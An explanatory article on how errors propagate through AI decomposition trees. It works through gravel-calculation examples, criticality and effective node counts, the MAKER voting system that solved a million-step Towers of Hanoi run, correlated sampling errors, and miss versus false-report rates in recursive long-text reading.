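# Fatal, recoverable and inconsequential errors in decomposition trees

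## Decomposition trees and the kinds of error in them

A decomposition tree is a way of answering a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones, answering those, and combining the answers. The smaller questions may be split too. The original question is the root of the tree, and the questions simple enough to answer directly are its leaves. Each question, together with the step that answers it, is a node. The answer that a node passes to the question above it (its parent) is a subanswer, and the answer at the top is the root answer.

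AI researchers are particularly interested in such trees. Ought (2018), a non-profit that was trying to automate human deliberation, proposed recording people as they reasoned in this way and training machines to imitate them. A different person would work on each question, for perhaps 15 minutes, and could reply or put subquestions to other people, seeing nothing of their work except their replies. Ought hoped that such a system would be easier to trust, because a bad outcome could only result from a series of steps that people had endorsed.

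Ought's programming tutorial replaces the people with a language model, a program that generates text. *Asking subquestions* has the model write two to five subquestions that would help answer a question. *Recursive amplification* adds a depth setting. At depth 0 the model answers directly, at depth 1 it first answers one layer of subquestions, and at depth 2 those have subquestions of their own. The trees grow quickly with depth. With three subquestions per question, a tree of depth 6 has 1,093 nodes.

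A four-node tree is enough to show where errors arise. Suppose a builder has 12 tonnes of gravel and wants to know whether it will cover a car park. This root question has three subquestions: how large is the car park (100 square metres), how deep must the layer be (5 centimetres), and how much does a cubic metre of gravel weigh (1.6 tonnes)? The combining step multiplies the three answers to get 8 tonnes and compares this with the 12 available, so the root answer is yes.

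The split, a subanswer or the combination can be wrong. If the split leaves out the depth, or asks for the area of the whole plot, three correct subanswers will not help. Someone might also measure the car park badly, which makes a subanswer wrong, or add where they should multiply when combining the subanswers. Nicolini (2026), in *Toward a reliability theory of AI compound systems*, gives each of these a separate yes-or-no variable (the split is valid, each child question has a correct answer, the merge works) and warns against lumping them together as a failure of the model. The distinction matters for repairs, since asking a subquestion again may fix a bad measurement but not a split with the wrong subquestions.

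### The all-or-nothing model

In the simplest model of reliability, an error at any node makes the root answer wrong. If a tree has N nodes and each errs independently with probability e, the root answer is right with probability (1 − e)^N. For a tree of 1,000 nodes, that is about four times in 100,000 when e is 1%, and 37% of the time when e is 0.1%.

The formula also gives the error rate needed for a target probability of success. For a chain of N steps, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that guaranteeing success with probability 1 − δ requires an error rate per step below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N). For 1,000 steps and a 90% target, that is about 0.0001, or one error in some 9,500 answers. The approximation δ/N gives nearly the same figure and shows that a tree with ten times as many nodes needs about a tenth of the error rate.

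Work on multi-hop questions, which need several facts in sequence, often makes the same assumption. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) defines success as success at every hop, so the overall probability is the product of the hops' conditional probabilities, and small errors at each step become catastrophic over a long chain. That definition is doubtful, though the conclusion follows from it.

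The quantity (1 − e)^N is the probability that no error occurs anywhere in the tree, which can be much lower than the probability that the root answer is right. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for a similar bound, which covers a fault-free history of claims and leaves open whether the last claim is correct. Liu and colleagues' threshold is for the worst case, a process that can never undo an error once it has accepted one, and they note that a system able to repair its errors need not meet it. Some errors don't need repair. If a surveyor reports 120 square metres instead of 100, the gravel tree no longer has a fault-free history, but the calculation then gives 9.6 tonnes, so 12 tonnes is still enough.

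### Four classes of error

You can find out what a particular error does by replacing one node's answer with the wrong one in an otherwise correct run, letting every other node work correctly on the input it receives, and looking at the root's answer. The test is worth running twice, once with any later checking switched off and once with it on.

An error is *inconsequential* if the root answer stays right even though nobody corrects the error. It is *quality-lowering* if the root answer gets worse but stays acceptable. It is *recoverable* if the root answer is wrong without checking but right with it, because a later step detects and repairs the error. It is *fatal* if it makes the root answer wrong even with checking.

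The condition on the other nodes applies to their own work, not to whether their answers are true. An example in *THOR* (2026) shows why. The question is which university the author of *The Hobbit* attended. The step that should identify the author picks Peter Jackson, who directed the films, and the next step looks up where Jackson studied without making any mistake of its own. *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs* formally describes decomposition as substituting subanswers into question templates. Here the model substituted the wrong name and then correctly answered a different question. A check that only tests whether the evidence supports the answer will pass the lookup. Both subanswers are false, but only the first node erred, and its error is fatal.

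Whether an error is fatal depends partly on what counts as success. Suppose the builder has no gravel yet and asks how much to order, and any order that covers the car park is acceptable. The table shows how three mistakes about the area affect each question.

| Area reported (true value 100 m²) | Calculated need (true value 8 t) | "Will 12 tonnes be enough?" | "How much should I order?" |
|---|---|---|---|
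| 80 m² | 6.4 t | Yes: inconsequential | Part of the car park stays bare: fatal |
| 120 m² | 9.6 t | Yes: inconsequential | 1.6 t left over: quality-lowering |
| 200 m² | 16 t | No: fatal | 8 t left over: quality-lowering |

If a reader considers eight surplus tonnes more than a loss of quality, the criterion for a good order also needs an upper limit, and the last entry changes class again.

Whether an error is fatal also depends on what the parent does with the subanswer. Suppose a misplaced decimal point puts the weight of gravel at 16 tonnes per cubic metre. A parent that multiplies whatever it receives will calculate a need of 80 tonnes and answer no, so the error is fatal. The error is recoverable if the parent compares the figure with the weight of lead, about 11 tonnes per cubic metre, and sends the question back. In Ought's *Answering subquestions*, the subanswers are added to the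 prompt for the original question as advice. Its worked example asks what effect creatine has on cognition. The model that writes the final answer may have learned something about creatine in training, and it may override a bad subanswer or defer to it, which the shape of the tree does not determine.

Detecting an error counts as recovery only if the model also repairs it. In *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) inserted prompts telling a language model, Qwen3-8B, that its earlier reasoning contained an error, and sorted the responses. While the model was still on its first solution, it properly corrected the error in 67.1% of cases and made what the researchers call a fake correction in 32.4%, changing the wording but continuing to reason from the old mistake. Once it had moved on to alternative solutions, fake corrections rose to 64.2% and refusals to 31.1%. Counting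 every acknowledged error as a recovery would have badly overstated the repair rate.

### Criticality and the effective node count

Two probabilities describe how much a node matters. Let s be the chance that an error at the node would turn a right root answer into a wrong one if nobody corrected it, and let r be the chance that a later step catches and repairs such an error. The node's criticality, the probability that the root answer is wrong given that this node erred and the others did not, is then

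c = s(1 − r).

A node has c = 1 if its errors always matter and nobody checks it. If all N nodes are like that, the all-or-nothing model is exact. Both s and r are averages over the errors a node actually makes. In the gravel tree, underestimating the area never matters, and neither does an overestimate up to 150 square metres, so s for the area question depends on how often surveyors overestimate the area by more than half.

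Now let each node err independently with probability e, and let each error do the harm that it would do alone. Node i then ruins the root answer with probability e·c_i, and the root answer is right with probability

(1 − e·c_1)(1 − e·c_2) … (1 − e·c_N) ≈ 1 − e(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N),

where the approximation is good as long as the total failure probability is small. The sum of the criticalities has taken the place of N. It is the effective node count.

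Suppose a tree has 1,000 nodes. In 400 of them an error never changes the root answer, so s = 0. In the other 600 an error would always change it if left unrepaired, but later steps repair 80% of these errors, so s = 1, r = 0.8 and c = 0.2. The effective node count is 600 × 0.2 = 120. For the root answer to be right 90% of the time, e can be at most about 0.0009 (the linear approximation gives a slightly stricter 0.0008), compared with 0.0001 under the all-or-nothing model. Excluding the 400 nodes where errors don't matter raises the allowed e by a factor of 1.7, and the 80% repair rate raises it by a further factor of five.

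Nicolini's note gives a related result. It calls a set of nodes essential if the root can fail only when at least one of them fails. The probability of root failure is then at most the sum of the failure probabilities in that set. If the 400 idle nodes stay harmless in every combination, the remaining 600 form such a set, and the bound permits an e of about 0.00017. This is five times stricter than the criticality calculation, because the bound counts an essential node in full even when later steps would repair most of its errors. Repair inside the node does help, since it lowers the node's own failure rate. Unlike the criticality formula, the bound holds however the errors are correlated.

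Jiang and colleagues use a bound that lies between the two. They suppose that each error in a reasoning trace becomes decisive for the final answer with probability at most κ, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most κ times the expected number of errors. The same κ applies to every error, wherever it occurs. Another proposal, for generated text, sorts tokens (words or pieces of words) into two groups. A familiar argument holds that a model with an error rate of e = 1% per token will get only (1 − e)^n = 37% of outputs right when they are n = 100 tokens long. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) reply in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only some 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. They replace (1 − e)^n with (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k), where k is the number of these key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates of the key tokens and the other tokens. Their formula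 gives the other tokens a very low error rate, whereas criticality puts no limit on how often an unimportant node can be wrong. They describe their model as a synthesis of other people's findings, and nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so the model is still a conjecture about how reliability falls with length.

Criticality also resolves a puzzle about checking. Roush (2013), in *Justification and the Growth of Error*, observed that if potential error grows with every added step, then proof-checking or consulting an expert could never improve anyone's reliability, because both add steps. This follows if we count nodes, but not if we sum their criticalities. Suppose that one added step checks ten nodes with s = 1 and repairs 80% of their errors. The repairs lower the effective node count by 8. False alarms, in which the new step replaces a right subanswer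 with a wrong one, raise it by at most 1, provided that the step errs no more often than the other nodes. Checking each node separately is less clearly worthwhile, since each check removes 0.8 and may add as much as 1.

The quality of the check limits what retries can do. In the procedure that Liu and colleagues analyse, each step generates a candidate answer, a check accepts or rejects it, and a rejection leads to another attempt, up to a maximum of R. The run stops if all R attempts at a step fail the check. If the check rejects a candidate with probability ρ, and a fraction α of the accepted candidates are wrong, the step fails with probability

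ρ^R + (1 − ρ^R)α.

More attempts reduce the first term, the chance of running out of tries, but they don't change α, which determines the outcome on a long chain.

### When one good answer is enough

The gravel question needs all three of its subanswers, which makes it an AND-type combination. In an OR-type combination, the children are alternative attempts at the same task, such as three separate searches for one document, and the parent needs only one good result and some way of recognising it. Nicolini's note compares the two. If K children are each right with probability p, independently, an AND-type parent has all it needs with probability p^K. An OR-type parent succeeds with probability q(1 − (1 − p)^K), where q is the chance that the split is sound and the selection works. With three children that are each right 70% of the time, and q = 1, the probability is 34% for the AND-type parent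 and 97% for the OR-type parent.

If one of the three searches fails and the other two are right, the root answer does not change. The one-error test therefore gives every child s = 0, so none of them adds to the effective node count. But all three searches can fail together, and at an error rate of 30% they do so in 2.7% of runs. A sum of criticalities does not include these failures.

### Independence, and errors that come one at a time

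The criticality formula depends on the assumptions that errors are independent and that they come one at a time, or at least behave as if they did.

The assumption that errors are independent is hard to defend for AI systems. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of language-model agents that work out the value-added tax on a transaction, uses the product of the success rates at each step only as a baseline for interpreting results, not to predict them. This is partly because a wrong classification early on can bias later reasoning about jurisdiction, rate and exemption, and partly because agents that read the same shared notes tend to fail together. Correlated errors can make the root answer either more or less reliable. Where every node must be right, errors concentrated in a few runs leave the other runs clean, so the tree does better than the product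 suggests for the same average error rate. In an OR-type combination, correlation hurts, since three searches that share one misreading of the question are little better than one.

The other assumption is already questionable in the worked example. With an e of 0.0009 across 1,000 nodes, a run contains nearly one error on average, and about 22% of runs contain two or more. The 90% figure holds only if errors that are harmless or repairable on their own remain so when they occur together. If every pair of errors were fatal, the same tree would be right about 74% of the time.

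It is easy to construct pairs of errors that each pass the test as inconsequential but together flip the root answer. If the area of the car park is reported as 120 square metres, the calculated need is 9.6 tonnes. If the depth is reported as 7 centimetres, it is 11.2 tonnes. The 12 tonnes is enough in either case, but with both errors the calculated need is 13.4 tonnes. Safety engineers look for such combinations, which they call minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of failures that together cause an accident. When an opponent chooses where the errors go, as in a debate between two AI systems, even a correct average over random errors is the wrong quantity, because the opponent will target the node with the highest criticality.

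Long chains of model reasoning seem to usually contain several errors. Jiang and colleagues used language models to mark the errors in solutions by Qwen3-8B and to link each error to the earlier one that caused it. First solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, contained on average 6.9 separate trees of errors, with 7.1 errors in each. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the averages were 1.1 trees and 2.1 errors. These counts depend on how accurately the models marked the errors. When the researchers corrected the error at the start of a tree, new errors appeared much more slowly, but when they corrected only its descendants, the original error kept causing new ones.

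## A million-step puzzle in which every error counts

The all-or-nothing model fits best when each step builds on the one before and the final answer has to contain every step. Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle of this kind. It starts with a stack of disks on the first of three pegs, arranged by size with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 aside, then the largest, then the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

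Leading language models used to solve the puzzle reliably with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved it with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

### One move per call

MAKER calls a language model separately for each move. Every call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, which lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top. Under the strategy, if the previous move did not involve disk 1, the smallest, the model should move disk 1 one peg clockwise (from the first peg to the second, the second to the third, or the third to the first). Otherwise it should make the only legal move that does not involve disk 1. The call returns a move and the resulting position, and both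 go into the next call's prompt, which contains no other record of earlier steps.

The decomposition tree for this puzzle is a line without branches. The first move is the leaf, the last move is the root, and the root answer is the full list of moves. The critical path, the chain of nodes whose answers decide the root answer, runs through all 1,048,575 nodes. Without repairs, every node has a criticality of 1, and a 90% chance of success requires an error rate of about one in ten million per move. The model that Meyerson and colleagues used made an error in roughly one in 1,000 replies.

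Short prompts help to keep the error rate stable. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model the choice between one long run and many short ones as a trade-off, in which errors become more frequent as the context grows but each handoff to a fresh call can lose information. Over a million handoffs, a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each would alone cut the success rate to 35%. In Towers of Hanoi the handoff need not lose anything, because three short lists describe the position completely and the right move depends only on the position and the previous move. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per step hardly changed as they added disks.

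### Voting on every move

For each move, MAKER samples replies from the model until one answer has k more votes than any other. Meyerson and colleagues call this first-to-ahead-by-k voting. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly.

To work out how often the right answer wins, they assume the worst case, in which all the wrong replies agree. A right answer with probability p then races against a single wrong answer with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and switch every vote. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and the original is (p/(1 − p))^k times as probable, since it has k more right votes than wrong ones. The right answer therefore wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). If s now stands for the number of steps, and errors are independent, the whole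 task succeeds with probability

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

Suppose 1% of replies are wrong, so (1 − p)/p is 1/99. With k = 3, the wrong answer wins about one step in 970,000. The full puzzle has slightly more steps than that, so the chance of finishing it without an error is 34%. With k = 4, the wrong answer wins about one step in 96 million, and the chance rises to 99%. The table shows the formula's results for the 20-disk puzzle at three error rates.

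| Wrong replies | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 0% | 34% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 98% |

Raising k by one divides the failure rate per step by p/(1 − p), which is 99 in the worked example. If a task has 99 times as many steps, k therefore only has to rise by one, so k grows with the logarithm of s. At a 1% error rate, k = 5 would be enough for a 99% chance of completing a task of 100 million steps. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, so the total number of calls grows only slightly faster than s.

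With voting, the model can have a 90% chance of success even if it is wrong in about one reply in 216 with k = 3, or one in 57 with k = 4, compared with one in ten million without voting. Replies to the same step are alternatives, like the three searches for one document in the previous section, so each reply has a criticality of zero.

The formulas also show why MAKER requests one move per call. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, and each move was right 99% of the time, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely correct. Under Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, the puzzle would then cost about 23,000 times as much as with single moves, for the same k.

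### What happened in the run

Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on a random sample of steps, which they could grade automatically because the strategy determines the right move at every step. They then projected how much each model would cost to have a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle. Among the proprietary models, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini was the cheapest by far, although gpt-4.1-nano cost less per token and o3-mini made fewer errors. gpt-4.1-mini needed a k of 3, which the formula gives for error rates between about 0.02% and 0.36%.

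They also ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 sampled steps, and no step went wrong in both runs. This is expected if errors are independent, since two runs with about ten errors each would share one only about 1% of the time. But the sample is too small to rule out shared errors at a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, or some 300 steps in the full puzzle.

In the full run, MAKER discarded and resampled any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or broke the required format, a step Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. At step 539,011, for example, one reply treated disk 2 as movable although disk 1 lay on top of it, so it counted three legal moves where the strategy expects one. The model then repeated the same reasoning until it reached the 2,048-token limit.

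The run was a complete success. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third vote, as the theory predicts. A single success is weak evidence of how often MAKER would succeed, since a system that fails half the time would also have an even chance of succeeding on its first run. The votes on individual steps are better evidence, and they show that some steps were harder than others.

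Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The right move was to take disk 2 from the third peg to the second. In the wrong replies, the model read the third peg's list from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. The wrong replies disagreed about where disk 13 belonged in the list, which split their votes between two answers. If only these three answers received votes, the right one must have had between eight and ten of the 18. The model was therefore wrong about half the time on this step, compared with about one time in 1,000 overall. A few lines of code that tested whether a move was legal would have rejected both wrong answers, but MAKER's parser checked only the format and whether each disk appeared exactly once.

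Meyerson and colleagues also counted collisions, steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the whole puzzle would have no more than one or two collisions. There were many more when they kept overlong replies, especially if they also repaired malformed replies instead of discarding them. Discarding such replies barely changed the average error rate. It helped mainly by removing errors that several replies shared.

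### When repeated samples share an error

The formula allows for wrong replies that agree with each other, but not for wrong replies that cluster at particular steps, where p is then far below its average. If the right answer at a step is only 1.5 times as likely as a wrong one, it wins with probability 77% at k = 3. Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that a chain in which every stage must be right is at most as reliable as its worst stage, so one such step would limit the whole run to 77%. Raising k to 12 would bring that step above 99%. If the model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one, raising k makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

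Anchan and Sen analyse a simple version of the problem. With probability ρ, a single draw determines all the replies to a step, and otherwise the replies are independent. If each reply is wrong with probability ε, the step fails at a rate of at least about ρε, however many votes there are. For the 20-disk puzzle, with ε at one in 1,000 and a 90% success target, ρ must be below about one in 10,000. As an illustration, they use a correlation of 0.12, similar in size to the one they saw in a small pilot with another model and task. About 126 steps of the puzzle would fail at that correlation.

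Other tasks show much stronger correlations. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program was correct. Repeated samples from one model were wrong on nearly the same questions (median correlation 1.00), and a majority vote of three gained almost nothing. These questions call for judgement, and a model that misjudges a case will tend to misjudge it again. In Towers of Hanoi, the prompt states exactly what to do, so most errors are probably occasional slips, which voting is good at removing.

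Majority voting can also pick the same wrong answer repeatedly. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), a study of how models plan workflows, compared two ways of generating candidates, with a majority vote choosing the winner in each. With the model Qwen3.5-9B, the same wrong plan won both votes on 14 of the 15 tasks where both failed. With GPT-4o-mini, whose candidates differed more between the two methods, this happened on only 5 of 22 such tasks.

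*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports a more severe failure. On one test of whether models can check altered mathematical solutions, majority voting cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B from 76% to 32%. This is the model with the lowest projected cost in Meyerson and colleagues' calculations for the Hanoi puzzle. The paper's explanation is that voting reinforces a mistaken rule that the model applies consistently. But a majority vote can at most double an error rate, because at least half the replies must be wrong whenever the majority is wrong. Here the error rate nearly tripled, from 24% to 68%, so something else must also have differed between the two conditions.

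Models that reason at length before answering make fewer errors, but their wrong answers coincide more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincided. With reasoning on, the rate rose in all ten comparisons, for example from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right also fell by a factor of 2.7, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. For MAKER, the fall in that share matters more, because the voting formula already assumes that all wrong answers coincide.

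Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the prompt between samples, so that a single wording can't mislead every reply. There is little evidence that this helps. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, three-way voting over identical prompts changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points on 30 test items. Voting over three different versions of the prompt added between 0.19 and 1.11 points. A further sample of 93 items did not confirm a benefit.

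### Which wrong moves are fatal

Meyerson and colleagues count a run as successful only if it contains no errors. They accept that many real tasks tolerate a few errors, but argue that a task that tolerates none forces researchers to deal with every kind of error likely to arise.

If the tower only had to end up on the third peg, a player could always recover from a wrong but legal move by undoing it. The error would only lower the quality of the solution, by adding at most two moves.

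However, MAKER's calls would not undo the move. They apply the strategy to whatever position they receive, and the strategy reaches the third peg only from positions on the shortest route. For example, with two disks, the first call moves disk 1 to the second peg, and the second call moves disk 2 to the third. The third call should put disk 1 on top of disk 2, but suppose it moves disk 1 back to the first peg. The next two calls follow the strategy and move disk 2 to the second peg and disk 1 on top of it, which completes the tower on the wrong peg.

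The same is true of any number of disks. A run's state is its position together with whether disk 1 moved last. Under the strategy, each state can be reached from at most one other, and each state on the correct route comes from the one before it on that route, so a run that has left the route can never rejoin it. A wrong legal move is fatal even under the looser standard, because the tower ends up in the wrong place although every later call does its own work correctly. The error is fatal because of the prompt rather than the puzzle itself. If each call had to find the best move towards the third peg from the current position, the error would only add extra moves, but each call would be much harder.

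A wrong report of the position does a different kind of damage. MAKER has no physical board, so the position exists only in the text passed from one call to the next. If a call makes the right move but lists two disks on the wrong pegs, the parser accepts the list, though it would reject one with a missing or repeated disk. Later calls then work from a position that the recorded moves never produced, and even a call that could plan its own route would be solving the wrong puzzle. A program could recover the true position by replaying all the moves from the start, but a call that sees only the latest move and position cannot. A mistake in the position reported by the last call would be inconsequential as long as the moves were right, because no later call uses it.

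### What the researchers supplied

Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt and decided in advance that each step would be one move. They say they were testing execution (following a plan) rather than insight (finding one), and they acknowledge that a short program can solve Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle was convenient because its steps are nearly uniform, each has exactly one right answer, and replies can be compared character by character. A task with several acceptable answers at each step would need some way of deciding which replies agree.

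Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at removing some of this help in a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers. The model itself split each problem into two simpler ones and a way of combining them, and other calls voted on the proposed splits and on the combined answers. With a high enough k, the system solved every five-digit problem and 95% of the six-digit ones. This is promising for small trees, but it is little evidence about whether a model could find a reliable split for a task of a million steps.

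Follow-up work in 2026 has been mostly theoretical, and no one seems to have independently replicated the million-step run. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as an example of its general theory, in which cross-checks between agents keep errors from building up with depth. It describes the match as structural, because MAKER relies on repeated random samples while the theory relies on checks that follow fixed logical rules. The theory also leaves out confidently wrong messages, such as the model produced at step 10,241.

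## Looking up one fact in a long text: path length against node count

In Towers of Hanoi the critical path runs through every node, so every wrong move matters. But in a search of a long text where one passage holds the answer, the nodes that read the other passages only have to report that they found nothing, and they do no harm unless they report something false.

### Reading by recursive calls

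A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and its answers often get worse well before the text fills it. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the text as a variable in a programming environment instead of putting it into the model. The root model is given only basic facts about the text, such as its length and first few characters, and writes code to examine it. The code can search for keywords, print excerpts, split the text into pieces and call a language model on each piece. The environment stores the replies in more variables, and the root model gets only a shortened version of whatever the code prints. It can combine the replies with code, for example by adding up counts, or pass them all to another call. It repeats this process until it has an answer.

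The root model therefore determines the shape of the decomposition tree as it runs. In most of the experiments the tree had only two levels, because the calls on the pieces could not make further calls. This setting is called a recursion depth of 1. At depths of 2 and 3, a call can split its own piece again, and at depth 0 the root model can use only code.

The test tasks differ in how the work grows with the length of the text. Each question in BrowseComp-Plus needs information from a few documents among 1,000, so the work stays roughly constant as documents are added. *Oolong* (2025) introduced the OOLONG benchmark, on which leading models did poorly and where the work grows in proportion to the length. In the version used here, the text is a list of general-knowledge questions. The model must classify the answer to each as a place, a person, a number or something else, and then say, for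 example, which of two categories is more common. OOLONG-Pairs uses the same kind of list but asks for every pair of users whose questions meet certain conditions, so the number of pairs to consider grows with the square of the length.

The table shows scores with GPT-5 as the root model and the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the calls. BrowseComp-Plus scores are percentages of correct answers, and OOLONG scores are averages out of 100. OOLONG-Pairs uses F1 scores, which are lower when an answer lists wrong pairs or leaves out correct ones.

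| Task | Work | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | constant | 6–11 million | 0 (too long) | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| OOLONG | linear | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | quadratic | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

The system did best on the task with by far the longest texts. The tasks differ in other ways too, but GPT-5 on its own showed a similar pattern when the researchers varied the length of each task. It still found a single phrase in very long texts, but its scores on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs fell at much shorter lengths.

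BrowseComp-Plus hardly needs the recursive calls, because code can search the documents without a model reading them all. The root model scored 88% with code alone, and OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94% when it received the documents as a file. One question described a town festival named after a vegetable stew and asked who won the beauty pageant at its thirteenth celebration. The root model searched the 8.3 million tokens of documents for words from the question and for dishes and places it already knew of. It found a promising article and had one call read it. A second call reread the article to confirm the year, the anniversary and the winner, and a third shortened the winner's name. No model read the rest of the collection in full, so there was little chance of false reports from those documents. But if the keyword search had missed the article, the error would probably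 have been fatal.

### Misses and false reports

If nobody can guess how the passage will word the fact, keyword search doesn't help and the system has to read everything. Suppose the text has 1,000 passages, a separate call reads each one, and each node above combines ten replies. The tree has 1,000 leaves, 100 nodes above them, ten above those and the root, or 1,111 nodes in total.

A miss occurs when a node fails to pass on the true fact although it was in the material the node received. A false report occurs when a node passes on something false as the answer.

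A miss matters only on the critical path, which here consists of the leaf that reads the right passage and the three nodes above it. If each node misses 1% of the time, the fact reaches the top with probability 0.99^4, or 96%. Under the all-or-nothing model, the probability would be about one in 70,000. A 90% target allows a miss rate of 2.6% per node. This standard is lenient, but every node has to meet it because nobody knows in advance which four will matter. If the question needs three passages from different parts of the text, ten nodes matter, and a 1% miss rate still gives a 90% chance of success.

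A false report can come from any of the other 999 leaves. Suppose that a single one is enough to displace the truth. At a false-report rate of 1%, the tree produces about ten false reports per question, and the chance of none at all is about one in 23,000. A 90% target now requires a rate of about 0.01%, as for any 1,000 nodes under the all-or-nothing model. That is some 250 times stricter than the limit on misses. (The merging nodes could also invent answers, but they can't if they are simple code that forwards what it receives.)

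The gap widens as the text gets longer. With ten times as many passages, the path grows by only one node, and a 1% miss rate still leaves a 95% chance of no miss along the path, but the allowed rate of false reports falls to about 0.001%. The effective node count includes one node per level of the tree for misses and nearly one per leaf for false reports.

A leaf should therefore return nothing when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose the leaves miss 5% of facts but make false reports only 0.01% of the time, and the other nodes on the path miss 1%. The system is then right 83% of the time. If the leaves instead miss only 1% but make false reports 0.1% of the time, it is right 35% of the time. In one example in Zhang and colleagues' (2025) prompt, the code tells each call to answer only if it is confident in the evidence, which encourages leaves to return nothing when uncertain.

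### Telling true reports from false ones

So far, one false report has been enough to displace the truth. A parent that picks one of the reports at random does little better. With ten false reports and one true one, it is right about 10% of the time, and being right 90% of the time still requires a false-report rate of about 0.02%. To tolerate a much higher rate, the parent needs some way of telling which report is true.

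Sometimes the question itself provides a check. The stew question contained several clues, and a report about a different town's festival would probably have failed the check for a thirteenth anniversary. When a question has only one clue, the parent has less to check an answer against.

The parent can also go back to the passage, which is still in its variable. Suppose the merging nodes forward every report they receive, and the root has a fresh call check each one against the passage. If the check accepts 1% of the false reports and rejects 1% of the true ones, a 1% false-report rate at the leaves becomes an effective rate of 0.01%. Allowing for misses as well, the system is right 86% of the time. The check adds only about 11 calls to the original 1,111, because most leaves report nothing.

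This calculation assumes that the check's errors are independent of the leaf's. A passage about a similar festival in the next town may cause errors in both the leaf and the check, just as repeated votes from one model can share an error. If the check let through half of the false reports, the system would be right less than 1% of the time.

Other recursive systems give the parent less to check. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) formally defines a model that calls itself on subproblems, and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes models that solve a subproblem in a separate context and return only the answer. These papers deal with long reasoning rather than long texts, but if a reading system also returned only answers, the parent would have to make another call to see the evidence behind one.

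A leaf could also return a score. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained recursive systems on short tasks and tested them on texts 2 to 64 times longer, or on new subjects. In one run, the root model used a separate call to rate each of 300 tweets for relevance from 1 to 10, then sorted them with code. In the best result on new subjects, a relevant document outscored an irrelevant one 88% of the time (counting ties as half). If the same held for one relevant passage among 1,000, about 120 irrelevant passages would score higher, so the scores could produce a shortlist for checking but could not pick the answer.

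On another task, the calls judged whether a candidate answer was relevant to a question. After training, their balanced accuracy on the longer texts, which is the average of the success rates on relevant and irrelevant candidates, was 83%. The miss rate and the false-report rate therefore add up to 34%, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the two rates separately. If nearly all the errors were misses, the false-report rate could be as low as 0.01%, but a leaf would then miss about a third of the facts. The model was fairly small and the irrelevant candidates may have been unusually easy to mistake for relevant ones, so a strong model looking up a plain fact may do better, but these figures are still far from what a tree without checking would need.

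### Questions that need every passage

If the question is instead how many of the 1,000 passages mention a certain person, the critical path is the whole tree. Missing a mention in any passage makes the total too low, and reporting one that isn't there makes it too high. Unless errors cancel, the all-or-nothing model applies, and the limit of about 0.01% now covers both kinds of error. If code does the adding, only the 1,000 leaves can go wrong, which barely changes that limit.

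Measured error rates are much higher than this. After training, the calls in Zhang and colleagues' (2026) system labelled 84% of lines correctly in the longer OOLONG texts and 89% in the longer OOLONG-Pairs texts. Even at 89%, about 110 lines in 1,000 would have the wrong label, so an exact count would almost certainly be wrong.

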